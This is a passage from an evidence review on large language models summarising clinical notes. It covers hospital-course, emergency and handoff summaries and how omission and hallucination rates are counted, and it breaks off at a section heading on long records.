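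The ProbSum competition is further evidence that sequence-to-sequence models can handle these notes. The winners, Manakul, Fathullah and colleagues (2023), in *CUED at ProbSum 2023*, used several copies of Clinical-T5, a sequence-to-sequence model, fine-tuned on the notes. Van Veen and colleagues list a ROUGE-L of 30.1 for that system and 27.2 for GPT-4. The four teams that described their methods all used the subjective and assessment sections, and only two added the objective section. Gao and colleagues report that an earlier T5 model also did best without the objective section, which added noise. Choosing a shorter input and training on the task may therefore matter more than the type of model. However, ROUGE-L favours fine-tuned systems like the winners' because it rewards matching the reference's words.

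Source length cannot explain the result on patient questions. The questions average 83 tokens and fit easily into every model's window, yet the FLAN models still did worse. Heterogeneity may be the reason. Training may matter too, since Vicuna's developers tuned it on user-shared conversations, which resemble a patient's message more than a radiologist's findings. Separating these causes would require texts that differ in heterogeneity but not in length, but the six datasets differ in both.

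### Parity with clinicians and completeness against the source

The physicians favoured GPT-4's problem lists about as clearly as its impressions, although the notes required more than ten times as much compression. The physicians judged which of two summaries captured more, so their scores measure the gap between the model and the doctor. The notes could still have been harder to summarise, because a hard text can make both summaries worse. Suppose a note contains ten problems that the next doctor needs to know about, and the doctor's list has five of them and the model's six. The model's list would be rated more complete, but it would still lack four problems.

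One note that Van Veen and colleagues reproduce concerns a woman with cirrhosis who was in intensive care with low oxygen levels after surgeons had removed an implant from her infected hip. The doctor's list of her problems included the cirrhosis, respiratory failure and diabetes, but left out her low platelet count, although staff had just given her three bags of platelets. GPT-4 listed the low platelets and the anaemia but left out the cirrhosis, which is in the first line of the assessment. It also added eosinophilia, an excess of one type of white blood cell, although the share of those cells in the note is 0.0%. The physicians preferred the doctor's list, but both lists left out a serious problem.

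If a model matches the doctors, a hospital may lose little by using its summaries in place of theirs. But the next doctor can rely on a summary without opening the chart only if it covers enough of the important content, which nobody in the study counted. Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for summarisation studies, that without the clinical context nobody can tell whether a model has missed a fact or rightly filtered it out. The ProbSum prompt's limit of seven problems makes this even harder to judge, because even a perfect model would have to drop three problems for a patient with ten active ones.

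### Objections to the design

Bednarczyk and colleagues open their 2025 review by questioning the claim that models outperform medical experts. Most of their criticism addresses all 30 studies they reviewed, but several points apply directly to this study.

One recommendation is to evaluate at least 130 documents when testing tools that support clinical decisions. Van Veen and colleagues used 100 per task, but five physicians judged every document, which gave 1,500 comparisons for each of the three questions. That is enough to show an overall preference but not to rule out rare, dangerous errors. If a model makes a certain mistake in one note in a hundred, a sample of 100 notes has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

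Bednarczyk and colleagues also criticise the field's reliance on intensive care data from a single Boston hospital and the lack of tests on outside data. Van Veen and colleagues took all their progress notes from that hospital, and they call any extrapolation tentative. They did not fine-tune GPT-4, so it could not overfit to the notes in the way a fine-tuned model can. But the examples in its prompts came from the same hospital, so they would have shown it the local style. Van Veen and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not check whether GPT-4 was originally trained on any of the public datasets.

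For the progress notes, the summary credited to "experts" in the title is a set of headings that a doctor wrote while planning a patient's care, not to summarise the note for someone else. *BioNLP Workshop 2023 Shared Task 1A* (2023), by Gao, Dligach and colleagues, lists notes by first-year trainees among the sources and thanks two medical students for annotating the data. The comparison still matters in practice, because the next doctor reads such headings today, but it does not show that GPT-4 would beat an experienced doctor with time to write the best possible summary.

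According to Bednarczyk and colleagues, a good summary needs a defined reader and purpose. Van Veen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tailor their summaries to particular readers. They suggest choosing prompt examples to suit each specialty, but did not test this.

The most important limit for hospital use is that each source was a single document. Even the two-speaker conversations were each given as one transcript. *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning* (2025) describes ProbSum as a test on isolated segments of a record, not on a whole hospital stay. No model in the study had to combine a nurse's note with a surgeon's, determine which of two conflicting medication lists was current, or detect that a problem listed on Monday was gone by Thursday.

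## Hospital-course summaries: many authors, many notes

The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that explains what happened to a patient between admission and discharge, and why. The doctor who writes it has to draw on notes by everyone who treated the patient. Generating a hospital course therefore tests whether a summariser can merge many notes into one account, which Van Veen and colleagues could not test with single documents.

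Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues (2021), in *What's in a Summary?*, measured how much work that takes. They collected about two million notes from 109,726 admissions to Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York between 2010 and 2014, and paired each stay's notes with the hospital course written by a clinician. Their summarising systems predate large language models, so the systems' scores don't show how well current models perform. Their description of the notes is still useful because it doesn't depend on the model.

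### How much text a stay produces

The average stay lasted 5.8 days and produced 18.7 notes totalling about 11,800 tokens, while the average hospital course had 262 tokens. The mean compression ratio was 42.5, compared with 2.6 to 3.7 for the radiology datasets. The progress notes in Van Veen and colleagues' test needed about as much compression, but a hospital course is about eleven times as long as their problem lists and has to connect each problem with its tests, treatments and outcome.

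The compression ratio also varies widely between stays. Its standard deviation was 164.6, almost four times the mean, so some stays need far more compression than average.

The real charts were even longer. On clinicians' advice, Adams and colleagues kept only admission, progress and consult notes. They left out nursing notes, social workers' notes, radiology reports, structured data such as laboratory tables, and everything from earlier visits. They reasoned that doctors' notes now import most structured data and repeat the findings of reports. Doctors' notes repeat less of what nurses write, and a symptom recorded only by a nurse could not appear in the Columbia source text.

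The notes from an average Columbia stay would have fitted into GPT-4's context window in 2023. The notes from a very long stay can exceed even a window of two million tokens, according to *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026). But a current model can read all of a typical patient's notes, and the hard part is deciding what to keep.

### Copied text

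Clinicians copy text from earlier notes to save time and to include enough evidence for billing. In the Columbia notes, 23% of sentences exactly repeated an earlier one. That figure excludes sentences that someone edited after pasting.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) used a more sensitive test on 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, wrote between 2015 and 2020. It counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that test, 50.1% of words were duplicates. Of the duplicated text, 54.1% came from the note writer's own earlier text and the rest from someone else's notes. Doctors' progress notes and nurses' care plans were mostly duplicated text, while notes about a single event, such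 as an operation or a phone call, contained much less.

Notes have also grown longer and more repetitive. At Penn, the duplicated share of the text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise is probably an artefact, because the collection starts in January 2015 and the first notes had few earlier ones to match. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021), a study of clinic notes at a university hospital in Oregon, largely avoided this problem by comparing each note only with the same author's previous note about the patient. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, and the median share of repeated text rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. In 2018 clinicians typed 29% of the text and copied 15%, and templates supplied the other 56%.

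Residents (doctors in specialist training) copy more of their notes than senior doctors do. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* reports that residents copied 50% of the text in their notes and typed 16%, while senior doctors copied 17% and typed 26%. Residents' progress notes grew by 21% between 2017 and 2022.

Longer notes do not always make a longer chart. *SPEER* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2024) returned to Columbia and used 167,000 admissions from 2020 to 2023, which averaged 28 notes and about 11,000 tokens. Its sample from 2010 to 2014, before the hospital changed its record system, averaged 41 notes and about 12,000 tokens. That note count is higher than in the 2021 study, probably because the two papers selected notes differently. Since total length can stay similar while notes get longer, a hospital cannot use the trend towards longer notes in Oregon and Philadelphia to predict how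 much text its own stays will produce.

Copying makes a reader, human or machine, get through more text to find the same facts. A copied sentence also takes on the date of the note it is pasted into. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* warns that clinicians can copy lists of symptoms and examination findings that have since changed, which puts outdated information into later notes. Steinkamp and colleagues add that an error can spread through a record until there are too many copies to correct.

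A summariser that copies faithfully will pass such errors on. Adams's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, gives an example from a model trained on the Columbia data. The model copied the words "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note. By discharge the patient was gravely ill, and the clinicians who checked the summary marked the line as incorrect.

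Steinkamp and colleagues attribute the copying to record systems rather than to individual clinicians. Most systems require a new document for every visit and every day in hospital, so the easiest way to keep an old but important fact visible is to paste it into the latest note. They warn that banning copying would scatter facts across more documents. Repetition in a chart is therefore some evidence of what clinicians consider important, but much text is also repeated without anyone choosing to repeat it.

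### Why repetition is a poor guide to importance

Software for summarising news often treats repetition as a sign of importance. LexRank, a method from 2004, links sentences that share words and gives the highest scores to those that resemble many others. This works well when five newspapers report the same storm, because each reporter decides separately what to mention. Adams and colleagues tried it on the Columbia notes and compared it with other ways of picking sentences. The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with the clinician's summary on a scale from 0 to 1.

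| Way of choosing sentences | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.17 |
| LexRank | 0.18 |
| A small neural network trained on past summaries | 0.27 |
| Greedy choice with sight of the clinician's summary | 0.50 |

LexRank did barely better than choosing sentences at random. A sentence's LexRank score correlated only weakly with its overlap with the clinician's summary (r = 0.29).

Adams and colleagues found two main reasons, both involving copied or imported text. Much of what recurs in a chart is administrative, such as names and dates, or comes from imported tables. LexRank also tends to select long sentences, because they share words with more of the other sentences. In these notes the longest "sentences" are often imported lists that the software failed to split. The sentences LexRank selected averaged 26.2 tokens, against 10.9 for the notes as a whole.

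Yet when Adams and colleagues counted medical concepts (diseases, drugs, procedures and laboratory results) instead of sentences, they found that concepts mentioned more often in the notes were clearly more likely to appear in the clinician's summary.

Both results can be true because the two methods measure different things. The concept count ignores names, dates and most other template text, and it gives a long imported list no extra weight for its length. It also captures repetition in different words. If a patient's kidneys fail, the admitting doctor, the kidney specialist and the ward team will each write something new about them, and every new sentence adds a mention. LexRank rates those sentences as less similar to each other than four pasted copies of the same medication list.

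The relationship is also only a tendency. Concepts mentioned often are more likely to belong in the summary, but rare mention doesn't justify leaving a concept out. For example, a new allergy may appear in only one sentence of the chart.

### Where the important facts are

The notes from an average stay mentioned 265 distinct medical concepts, and the clinician's summary kept 26. A summariser that picked 26 concepts at random would match two or three of the clinician's choices. The text shrank by a factor of about 43 but the number of concepts only by a factor of ten, because clinicians dropped repeated mentions and connecting words as well as whole concepts. As a result, medical terms made up 20.9% of the words in the summaries, compared with 14.1% in the notes.

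The later Columbia data gave a similar result with different software. In *SPEER*, Adams and colleagues grouped 1,666 mentions per stay into 473 concepts, and about 27 of these (5.7%) reached the clinician's summary. Newer work measures the same selection more strictly, by the share of source sentences that reach the summary.

Adams and colleagues then measured what share of the notes someone would have to read to find all the concepts in the clinician's summary. Reading in date order took 80% of the notes on average, and working backwards from the last note took 73%. Even the best possible order, which nobody could know without seeing the summary first, took 50%.

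The result for backward reading suggests that clinicians drop many facts along the way that the summary later needs. This is surprising, because they copy so much text forward that the last few notes ought to contain nearly everything. Even so, the most informative tenth of the notes held just over half of the concepts in the summary. A summariser that read only those notes would do well by most measures but still miss almost half of what the clinician included.

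Relevant concepts also appeared throughout each note, slightly more often near the beginning, where clinicians usually put the history, and near the end, where they put the plan. Truncating long notes will therefore lose relevant information wherever the cut falls.

These percentages probably understate how much a careful reader needs. The test counts a concept as found at its first mention, but the first mention of pneumonia does not reveal whether the patient recovered. Counting concepts also doesn't measure lost detail. In one labelling example from *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for detecting omissions, the summary records only that doctors removed a breathing tube, while the note records that they used a special catheter after a test for swelling. A concept count could mark the removal as covered, although the method could matter a great deal to the next anaesthetist.

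### From dates to problems

Clinicians write notes day by day, but they organise most hospital-course summaries by problem, Adams and colleagues found. A typical summary opens with one sentence on who the patient is and why they came in, then takes each problem in turn, with the relevant drugs, procedures and results. The author therefore has to collect the facts about each problem from several notes, perhaps ten for the heart and eight for the kidneys, and put them in order.

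Clinicians also reword the notes when they summarise them. Of the fragments that a summary shared with its notes, 64% were single words and 25% were pairs of words. The remaining 11% were very long and concentrated at the start of the summary, where clinicians had usually pasted the opening sentence from an earlier note. They mostly rewrote the rest, so a system that only extracts sentences can get the opening right but will struggle after that.

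Another test shows how much the style of a hospital course differs from that of the notes. For each sentence in a clinician's summary, the team looked for the closest match in the patient's own notes, and then for a similar sentence in other patients' summaries. The sentences from other patients overlapped with the clinician's about as well as those from the patient's own notes (ROUGE-1 of 0.58, against 0.52). When the program could choose the better match, it chose another patient's sentence 82% of the time.

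Adams and colleagues conclude that models could learn the phrasing of a hospital course from other summaries and take the facts from the notes. The result is also a reason for caution about scoring summaries by word overlap, because a summary assembled from text about other patients could score rather well.

### A constructed stay

An invented example shows how copying, scattered facts and reorganisation interact. A 74-year-old woman spends five days in hospital with pneumonia. She also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat for which doctors often prescribe a blood thinner such as apixaban to prevent strokes. Five doctors write her notes.

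| Note | Text |
|---|---|
| Monday, admission note | Cough and fever. Crackles at right lung base. Pneumonia, start ceftriaxone. Atrial fibrillation, takes apixaban. |
| Tuesday, progress note | Crackles at right lung base. Pneumonia, continue ceftriaxone. Atrial fibrillation, takes apixaban. CT: no clot, 9 mm nodule in left lung, repeat CT in three months. |
| Wednesday, cardiology consult | Atrial fibrillation with fast heart rate, start metoprolol. Apixaban stopped in May after a stomach bleed. |
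| Thursday, progress note | Crackles at right lung base. Pneumonia, improving on ceftriaxone. Atrial fibrillation, takes apixaban. |
| Friday, progress note | Crackles at right lung base. Pneumonia, improved, switch to tablets. Atrial fibrillation, takes apixaban, rate controlled on metoprolol. Home today. |

Suppose the summary has room for about five statements. The crackles that the admitting doctor heard through a stethoscope appear in four notes because the ward doctors copied the line each day. Possibly nobody had listened again by Friday. The lung nodule, which could be an early cancer, appears once. The notes are also inconsistent about whether the patient takes apixaban.

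Selection by frequency keeps whatever appears in the most notes: atrial fibrillation (five notes), the crackles, the pneumonia and "takes apixaban" (four each), and ceftriaxone (three). It leaves out the nodule, the bleed and the new heart drug. It also keeps the majority version of the apixaban statement, although three of those four notes are probably copies of the first. Counting concepts would correctly mark apixaban as important, because all five notes name it, but would not show which version is true.

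Selecting notes by recency keeps Friday's note. The resulting summary is better than the first because it includes the improvement in the pneumonia, the plan to send the patient home on tablets and the control of her heart rate with metoprolol. But it also omits the nodule, and it repeats Monday's "takes apixaban" with Friday's date, so that statement looks newer than the cardiologist's correction on Wednesday.

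Dating each statement by its first appearance would fix that error, since Monday comes before Wednesday. But the nodule would still rank below half a dozen newer statements, including the switch to tablets.

Selection by problem starts with a list of problems, then gathers what every note contains about each one. The two accounts of apixaban appear side by side under atrial fibrillation, so the conflict is at least visible. The cardiologist's version is more credible because it gives a month and a reason. But the patient might have restarted the drug since May, so the safest summary reports the disagreement and includes a request to check it before she goes home. The crackles are correctly treated as part of the pneumonia.

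A summariser that takes its list of problems from Friday's note, or from the reasons for admission, will find only pneumonia and atrial fibrillation, and miss the nodule. To include the nodule, it has to recognise that a finding mentioned in one line of a scan result is a separate problem, even though it is unrelated to the admission.

| Selection by | Apixaban | Lung nodule | Metoprolol |
|---|---|---|---|
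| Frequency | Wrong version likely | Left out | Left out |
| Recency | Wrong version likely | Left out | Kept |
| Problem | Conflict visible | Kept if listed as a problem | Kept |

Research on hospital-course summaries has mostly avoided contradictions of this kind. Adams's thesis sets aside inconsistencies between notes, on the grounds that most models of the time could not reason about them well. It treats resolving them as a separate step before summarisation. Current models reason much better, but in the notes from a real stay the two statements could be thousands of words apart.

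### Flawed reference summaries

The measurements so far are based on using the clinician's summary as the right answer, but clinicians also leave things out. Adams and colleagues cite a review by Kripalani and colleagues (2007) of studies on how often discharge summaries lack important information. The ranges show how much the studies' results differed.

| Information | Share of discharge summaries without it |
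|---|---|
| Diagnostic test results | 33–63% |
| Treatment or hospital course | 7–22% |
| Discharge medications | 2–40% |
| Test results still pending at discharge | 65% |
| Counselling of the patient or family | 90–92% |
| Follow-up plans | 2–43% |

These figures are old and cover whole discharge summaries, so they may overstate what is missing today. Adams and colleagues list causes that persist: search tools that make it hard to find information in the record, several authors each writing a part, little training in how to summarise, and lack of time.

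Such gaps distort any score that compares a model's summary with the clinician's. If the doctor forgot to mention the repeat CT and the model includes it, the model gets no credit and may lose precision. A model trained on thousands of such summaries can also learn to leave out follow-up plans.

Reference summaries can also contain information that the source notes do not support. MIMIC-III, an intensive care dataset from Boston, is the main public source of hospital-course data. In a version that Adams prepared for the thesis, the notes did not support 40% of the mentions of medical concepts in the clinicians' summaries. Some of that information may come from notes missing from the dataset, events on the day of discharge, tables, or things that the doctor knew but nobody had written down. Training a model on these pairs teaches it to hallucinate facts that are not in its source.

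Another public benchmark makes the task easier in a different way. *Discharge Me!*, a 2024 competition, asked teams to generate the hospital course for patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston data. The third-placed team, Liu, Nicolson and colleagues (2024, *e-Health CSIRO at "Discharge Me!" 2024*), gave its models the earlier sections of the same discharge summary instead of the notes from the stay. This input fit within about 2,800 tokens for 85% of patients. Adding radiology reports did not help, probably because the summary already included the relevant findings. Because a doctor had already done much of the selecting, a good score on this task is weak evidence that a model can choose facts from the full notes.

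In *SPEER*, Adams and colleagues handled unsupported content in clinicians' summaries by counting only the concepts that also appear in the notes, then measuring what share of them a model's summary covered. After training on the hospital's own summaries, Mistral and Zephyr, two open models with seven billion parameters each, covered 45% and 52% of these concepts on the 2020–2023 stays. Coverage rose to 57% and 59% when a separate, much smaller model first marked the concepts likely to matter.

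Both models are several generations old. They were trained to read 8,192 tokens, so another program had to delete the least promising sections of most charts first, which may have caused some of the omissions. The measure also does not account for important facts that the clinician forgot.

Clinicians can check a summary against the notes, although this is slow. For Adams's thesis, six clinicians examined 29 summaries of hospital stays by patients with HIV, who often have several illnesses. The summaries came from an older model than the two in *SPEER*. The clinicians had 703 notes to search. They checked items such as diagnoses, drugs and discharge plans, and found a mistake in 18% of the items. In 11% the details were incorrect, in 4% the item was not in the notes, and in 3% an important detail was missing. They judged 57% of the incorrect details and 37% of the missing ones serious enough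 to affect the patient's care.

Because the clinicians examined only items that the summary mentioned, the 3% is not an omission rate. They could mark a drug that lacked its duration, but not one that the summary left out.

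## Emergency department summaries: which facts are left out

A summary of an emergency visit is easier to check for omissions than a summary of a long hospital stay. A single doctor's note often covers the whole visit, so a reviewer can read it in a few minutes and mark every fact the summary should have kept.

For *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues drew 100 visits at random from 202,059 by adults whom the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, had treated and sent home between 2012 and 2023. The June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo each wrote a discharge summary from each visit's note. The prompt forbade adding anything not in the note, but did not list what a summary had to include. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with its note, section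 by section, and settled disagreements by discussion or by asking a senior doctor.

The median note had about 800 words and GPT-4's median summary had 235, a compression ratio of about 3.4. This is the same as for chest X-ray reports and far below the ratio of 42.5 for the Columbia hospital stays. GPT-4 had no length limit, so it could have kept more.

| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
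|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |
| None of the three | 33% | 10% |

GPT-4 made far fewer factual mistakes than its predecessor but left out relevant facts almost as often, though in summaries about a third shorter.

Many of the hallucinations came from the way the hospital had prepared the notes. Its software had blanked out identifying details, and sometimes clinical ones, and GPT-4 filled in such gaps 15 times, once with the word "headache". GPT-4 also added follow-up instructions and advice on when to return, which were often appropriate but not in the note. When Williams and colleagues excluded these errors, 47% of the summaries were free of error, another 47% contained an omission, and about 6% had only other kinds of error.

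### What GPT-4 dropped

The residents' comments list 64 omissions by GPT-4.

| What was missing | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal examination findings | 13 | A heart murmur |
| Imaging | 8 | All of the radiology results |
| Symptoms | 7 | Concern about a Tylenol overdose |
| Care given during the visit | 7 | A gynaecology consultation |
| Normal findings that mattered | 5 | No fever |
| Medicines the patient was taking | 4 | Oestrogen |
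| Past illnesses | 4 | A known clot in the lung |
| Allergies or past surgery | 4 | Removal of the gallbladder |
| Other, one each | 12 | Activation of the stroke team |

Examination findings were missing from 20% of the summaries, and parts of the history of the current complaint were missing from 10%. Hallucinations were concentrated in the plan and in a section for other events during the visit.

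The study did not test why summaries omit the most from the examination and the history, but the form of the notes may partly explain it. An examination section usually goes through the body part by part, and most of its entries are normal. The one abnormal entry looks much like the others and may be unrelated to the reason for the visit. A heart murmur hardly matters to the treatment of a cut hand, but the patient's own doctor may want to investigate it.

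The patient history is written in connected prose, and much of its meaning is in qualifiers. In one case, GPT-4's summary mentioned a patient's chest pain but left out that it had become constant, which was how it differed from the earlier pain.

These two sections also hold more facts than most of the others. The omission rate was 20% for the examination and lower for the presenting complaint, which is often a single phrase, but the chance of losing each fact may be the same. In the plan, GPT-4 added information that was not in the notes. Some notes gave no follow-up advice, but discharge summaries normally include it, so GPT-4 supplied the usual advice.

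### How much harm the errors could do

A senior emergency physician scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 for none to 7 for death. The mean score was 0.57, with inaccuracies averaging 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Because there were so many omissions, they made up about 60% of the total score.

Three errors scored 4 (potential for permanent harm) or more. The worst was a hallucination that scored 6. GPT-4 filled a blanked-out passage by attributing a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two were omissions that scored 4. One summary left out that staff had activated the stroke team, and another left out the measured pressure inside the eye, which can reveal acute glaucoma.

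One doctor gave all the scores, and all the patients had been well enough to leave. The same kind of omission could do more harm to a patient being admitted to a ward.

### Handoff notes for admitted patients

When a patient moves from the emergency department to a ward, the emergency team writes a handoff note. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied these notes for patients at a New York hospital. They trained Llama 2, a small open model with seven billion parameters, on 1,500 handoff notes that they had first corrected by hand. They used simple rules to copy in test results, vital signs and medication orders, and the model wrote the narrative parts. Three emergency physicians then rated the model's note and the original physician's note for 50 other patients.

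| Mean rating (1 to 5) | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Curation (choice of content) | 4.24 | 4.76 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The physicians' notes scored higher on every measure, with the smallest gap in completeness. But the averages don't show the most serious cases. The raters also scored how dangerous any gaps in a note would be if nobody corrected them, from 1 (life-threatening) to 5 (no risk). The model's notes received a 2 in 13 of 150 ratings (8.7%), the physicians' notes never received a 2, and no note received a 1. Because each note could receive several ratings, the 13 could belong to as few as five patients.

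The model's notes scored higher on automatic measures, however. They shared more two-word sequences with the corrected reference notes than the physicians' originals did (0.322 against 0.088), which is unsurprising, since the researchers had trained the model on notes corrected in the same way.

The comparison could be biased for or against the model. The three raters had helped to correct the training notes, and the physicians sometimes wrote down things they knew that were not in the source. The model could take in only 4,096 tokens, so a second model first removed the sentences it classed as least useful, and some facts may have been lost with them.

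In *Generative AI Summaries to Facilitate ED Handoff*, Genes, Simon and colleagues asked emergency clinicians to judge GPT-4's handoff summaries during their shifts in early 2024. The clinicians raised safety concerns in 6% of 50 cases, and six of their comments mentioned missing medications, laboratory results or other essential details. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, users of a chart-summary tool also reported missing information more often than hallucinations.

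### What 1.47% and 3.45% are percentages of

GPT-4 seems far safer in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which reported a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' consultations. The researchers ran 18 experiments, most with different prompts or workflows, on 25 consultations each, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. An error counted as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

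| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The hallucination and omission rates have different denominators. The paper's abstract mentions only the 12,999 sentences, so a reader can easily take both percentages as shares of that number. The omission rate was a little over twice the hallucination rate, but there were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations.

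Dividing by all transcript sentences also makes the omission rate look low, because many of them, such as greetings and repeated questions, do not belong in a note. If one transcript sentence in three contained something worth recording, GPT-4 would have omitted about 10% of those sentences.

Across the whole set of notes, major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, although Asgari and colleagues stress that an individual hallucination was more likely to be major than an individual omission (44% against 17%).

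The 450 notes came from more than one system. In one experiment, clinicians wrote the notes, which had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's notes. Among the rest, the number of omissions varied greatly with the prompt. When GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write from that list, it made 235 omissions in 25 notes, 47 of them major. Another prompt told it to include all important negative findings, record whether the patient had drug allergies, and give the dose and purpose of each medicine. With that prompt, it made 54 omissions, none of them major.

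This suggests that a model leaves out many facts because it hasn't been told what the reader needs. But the researchers, who all worked for Tortus AI, refined the prompts in the company's note-writing product by testing them repeatedly on the same consultations. The model would probably make more errors on new consultations than it did in the best result.

### From missing facts to incomplete summaries

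A model that rarely omits any given fact can still leave at least one needed fact out of many of its summaries. Suppose a summary needs 20 facts and the model drops each one 3% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it keeps all 20 is 0.97^20, or 0.54, so about 46% of summaries will lack at least one needed fact. The table gives the result for other values.

| Needed facts | 1% dropped | 3% dropped | 5% dropped |
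|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% | 64% |
| 40 | 33% | 70% | 87% |

If each summary needs 20 facts, a model could omit a given fact in only about one in 390 summaries to keep the share of incomplete summaries at 5%.

The share of summaries that are incomplete depends on whether omissions are independent, as well as on how often each fact is dropped. With 20 facts per summary and a 3% omission rate per fact, only 3% of summaries would be incomplete if the model always dropped all 20 facts together, but 60% would be if it never dropped more than one from the same summary. The San Francisco results are consistent with independence. Scattering 64 omissions at random over 100 summaries would leave about 47 with at least one, and the residents found 47.

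The consultation notes had 286 major omissions, or 0.64 per note, the same average as in San Francisco. The match is partly coincidence, because "major" is a stricter standard than "relevant" and the major omissions were concentrated in the worst experiments. Still, most of the gap between 3.45% and 47% arises because the first is a share of transcript sentences and the second is a share of summaries.

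Hallucination rates have the same problem. Khoruzhaya and colleagues quote a range from 1.47% to 61.6% across studies, and the lower figure is per sentence. If the 191 hallucinations in the consultation notes were scattered at random, they would affect about a third of the notes. A hospital cannot work out how many of its patients would have a faulty summary from an error rate without its unit (per fact, per sentence or per summary).

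### Newer models

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest repeat with more recent models, reported in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*. In November 2025 they gave GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp the first notes on 256 patients with acute poisoning at a hospital in Hubei, China. The models had to write the record of the senior doctor's first ward round, which includes a diagnosis and a treatment plan, so the task went beyond summarising. Three senior emergency physicians compared the results with the real records without knowing which was which.

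| Average per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The models invented information no more often than the doctors did, but they left out more than twice as much. If omissions fell at random, about three-quarters of GPT-5.1's records and about half of the doctors' would have at least one. Typical omissions were changes in vital signs and abnormal findings from abdominal examinations, so examination findings were prone to omission here too.

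DeepSeek nevertheless received the highest overall quality score, 24.14 out of 25 against 23.86 for the physicians, so raters can judge a record excellent while counting more gaps in it. The evidence on harm is weaker. Zhu and colleagues report significantly more high-harm records from the models (five for GPT-5.1 and eight for DeepSeek, against two for the physicians), but a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is not significant.

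Results were better on a shorter task. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, had GPT-4o condense notes from a patient's last hospital admission into the single sentence that opens an emergency note. Physicians rated 99 of these sentences more complete on average than the ones treating doctors had written (3.69 against 3.25 out of 5). Only one physician rated each case, checking both sentences against the notes the model had read. The treating doctors had also drawn on what they saw and heard at the bedside, so Golchini and colleagues call the model's advantage a likely upper bound.

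In one pair of summaries, a reviewer found that one left out that a patient with a known clot was not taking a blood thinner, while the other left out a detail that the first had included.

### Who decides that a fact was needed

In San Francisco the two residents initially agreed on 91.9% of judgements about omissions, less than for inaccuracies or hallucinations. That figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because most sections had nothing missing. The reported test statistic implies that the researchers counted agreement section by section. If so, the residents disagreed about roughly 8% of sections, while GPT-4's final tally was 64 omissions in 1,000 sections.

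The residents also counted some minor omissions, such as a missing positive test for cocaine that they noted was "not extremely relevant".

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, trained a small open model to draft discharge notes at a hospital in Seoul and found omissions in 6 of 50 drafts. Six emergency physicians had also written notes on the same cases, and 21 of their 36 notes on the six cases with omissions left out the same item as the model. Song and colleagues infer that the missing items were of low importance.

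The physicians took a median of 70 seconds to write a note, so they may have left out some items in haste, and 15 of the 36 notes did include the item. A model that agrees with these hurried doctors matches what doctors usually write, which may differ from what the next clinician needs.

Emergency doctors made that judgement in all the studies of discharge and handoff notes. The readers are usually other people, such as the family doctor who sees the patient a week later or the ward team that takes over that night. Genes and colleagues recommend that future studies ask the recipients.

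## Long records: order of events, context length and retrieval

An 800-word emergency note fits in any current model's context window, but a long hospital stay produces far more text. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025) studied stays of at least a week at a US hospital. The notes for one stay averaged 74,000 to 108,000 tokens, depending on the task, and the longest set had 1.4 million.

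During a long hospital stay, doctors may suspect a diagnosis and later rule it out, or start a drug and later stop it. The summary has to give the latest diagnoses and treatment and, where it matters, how they changed. The model therefore has to find the relevant passages and get the order of events right.

### Three ways to fit a record into a model

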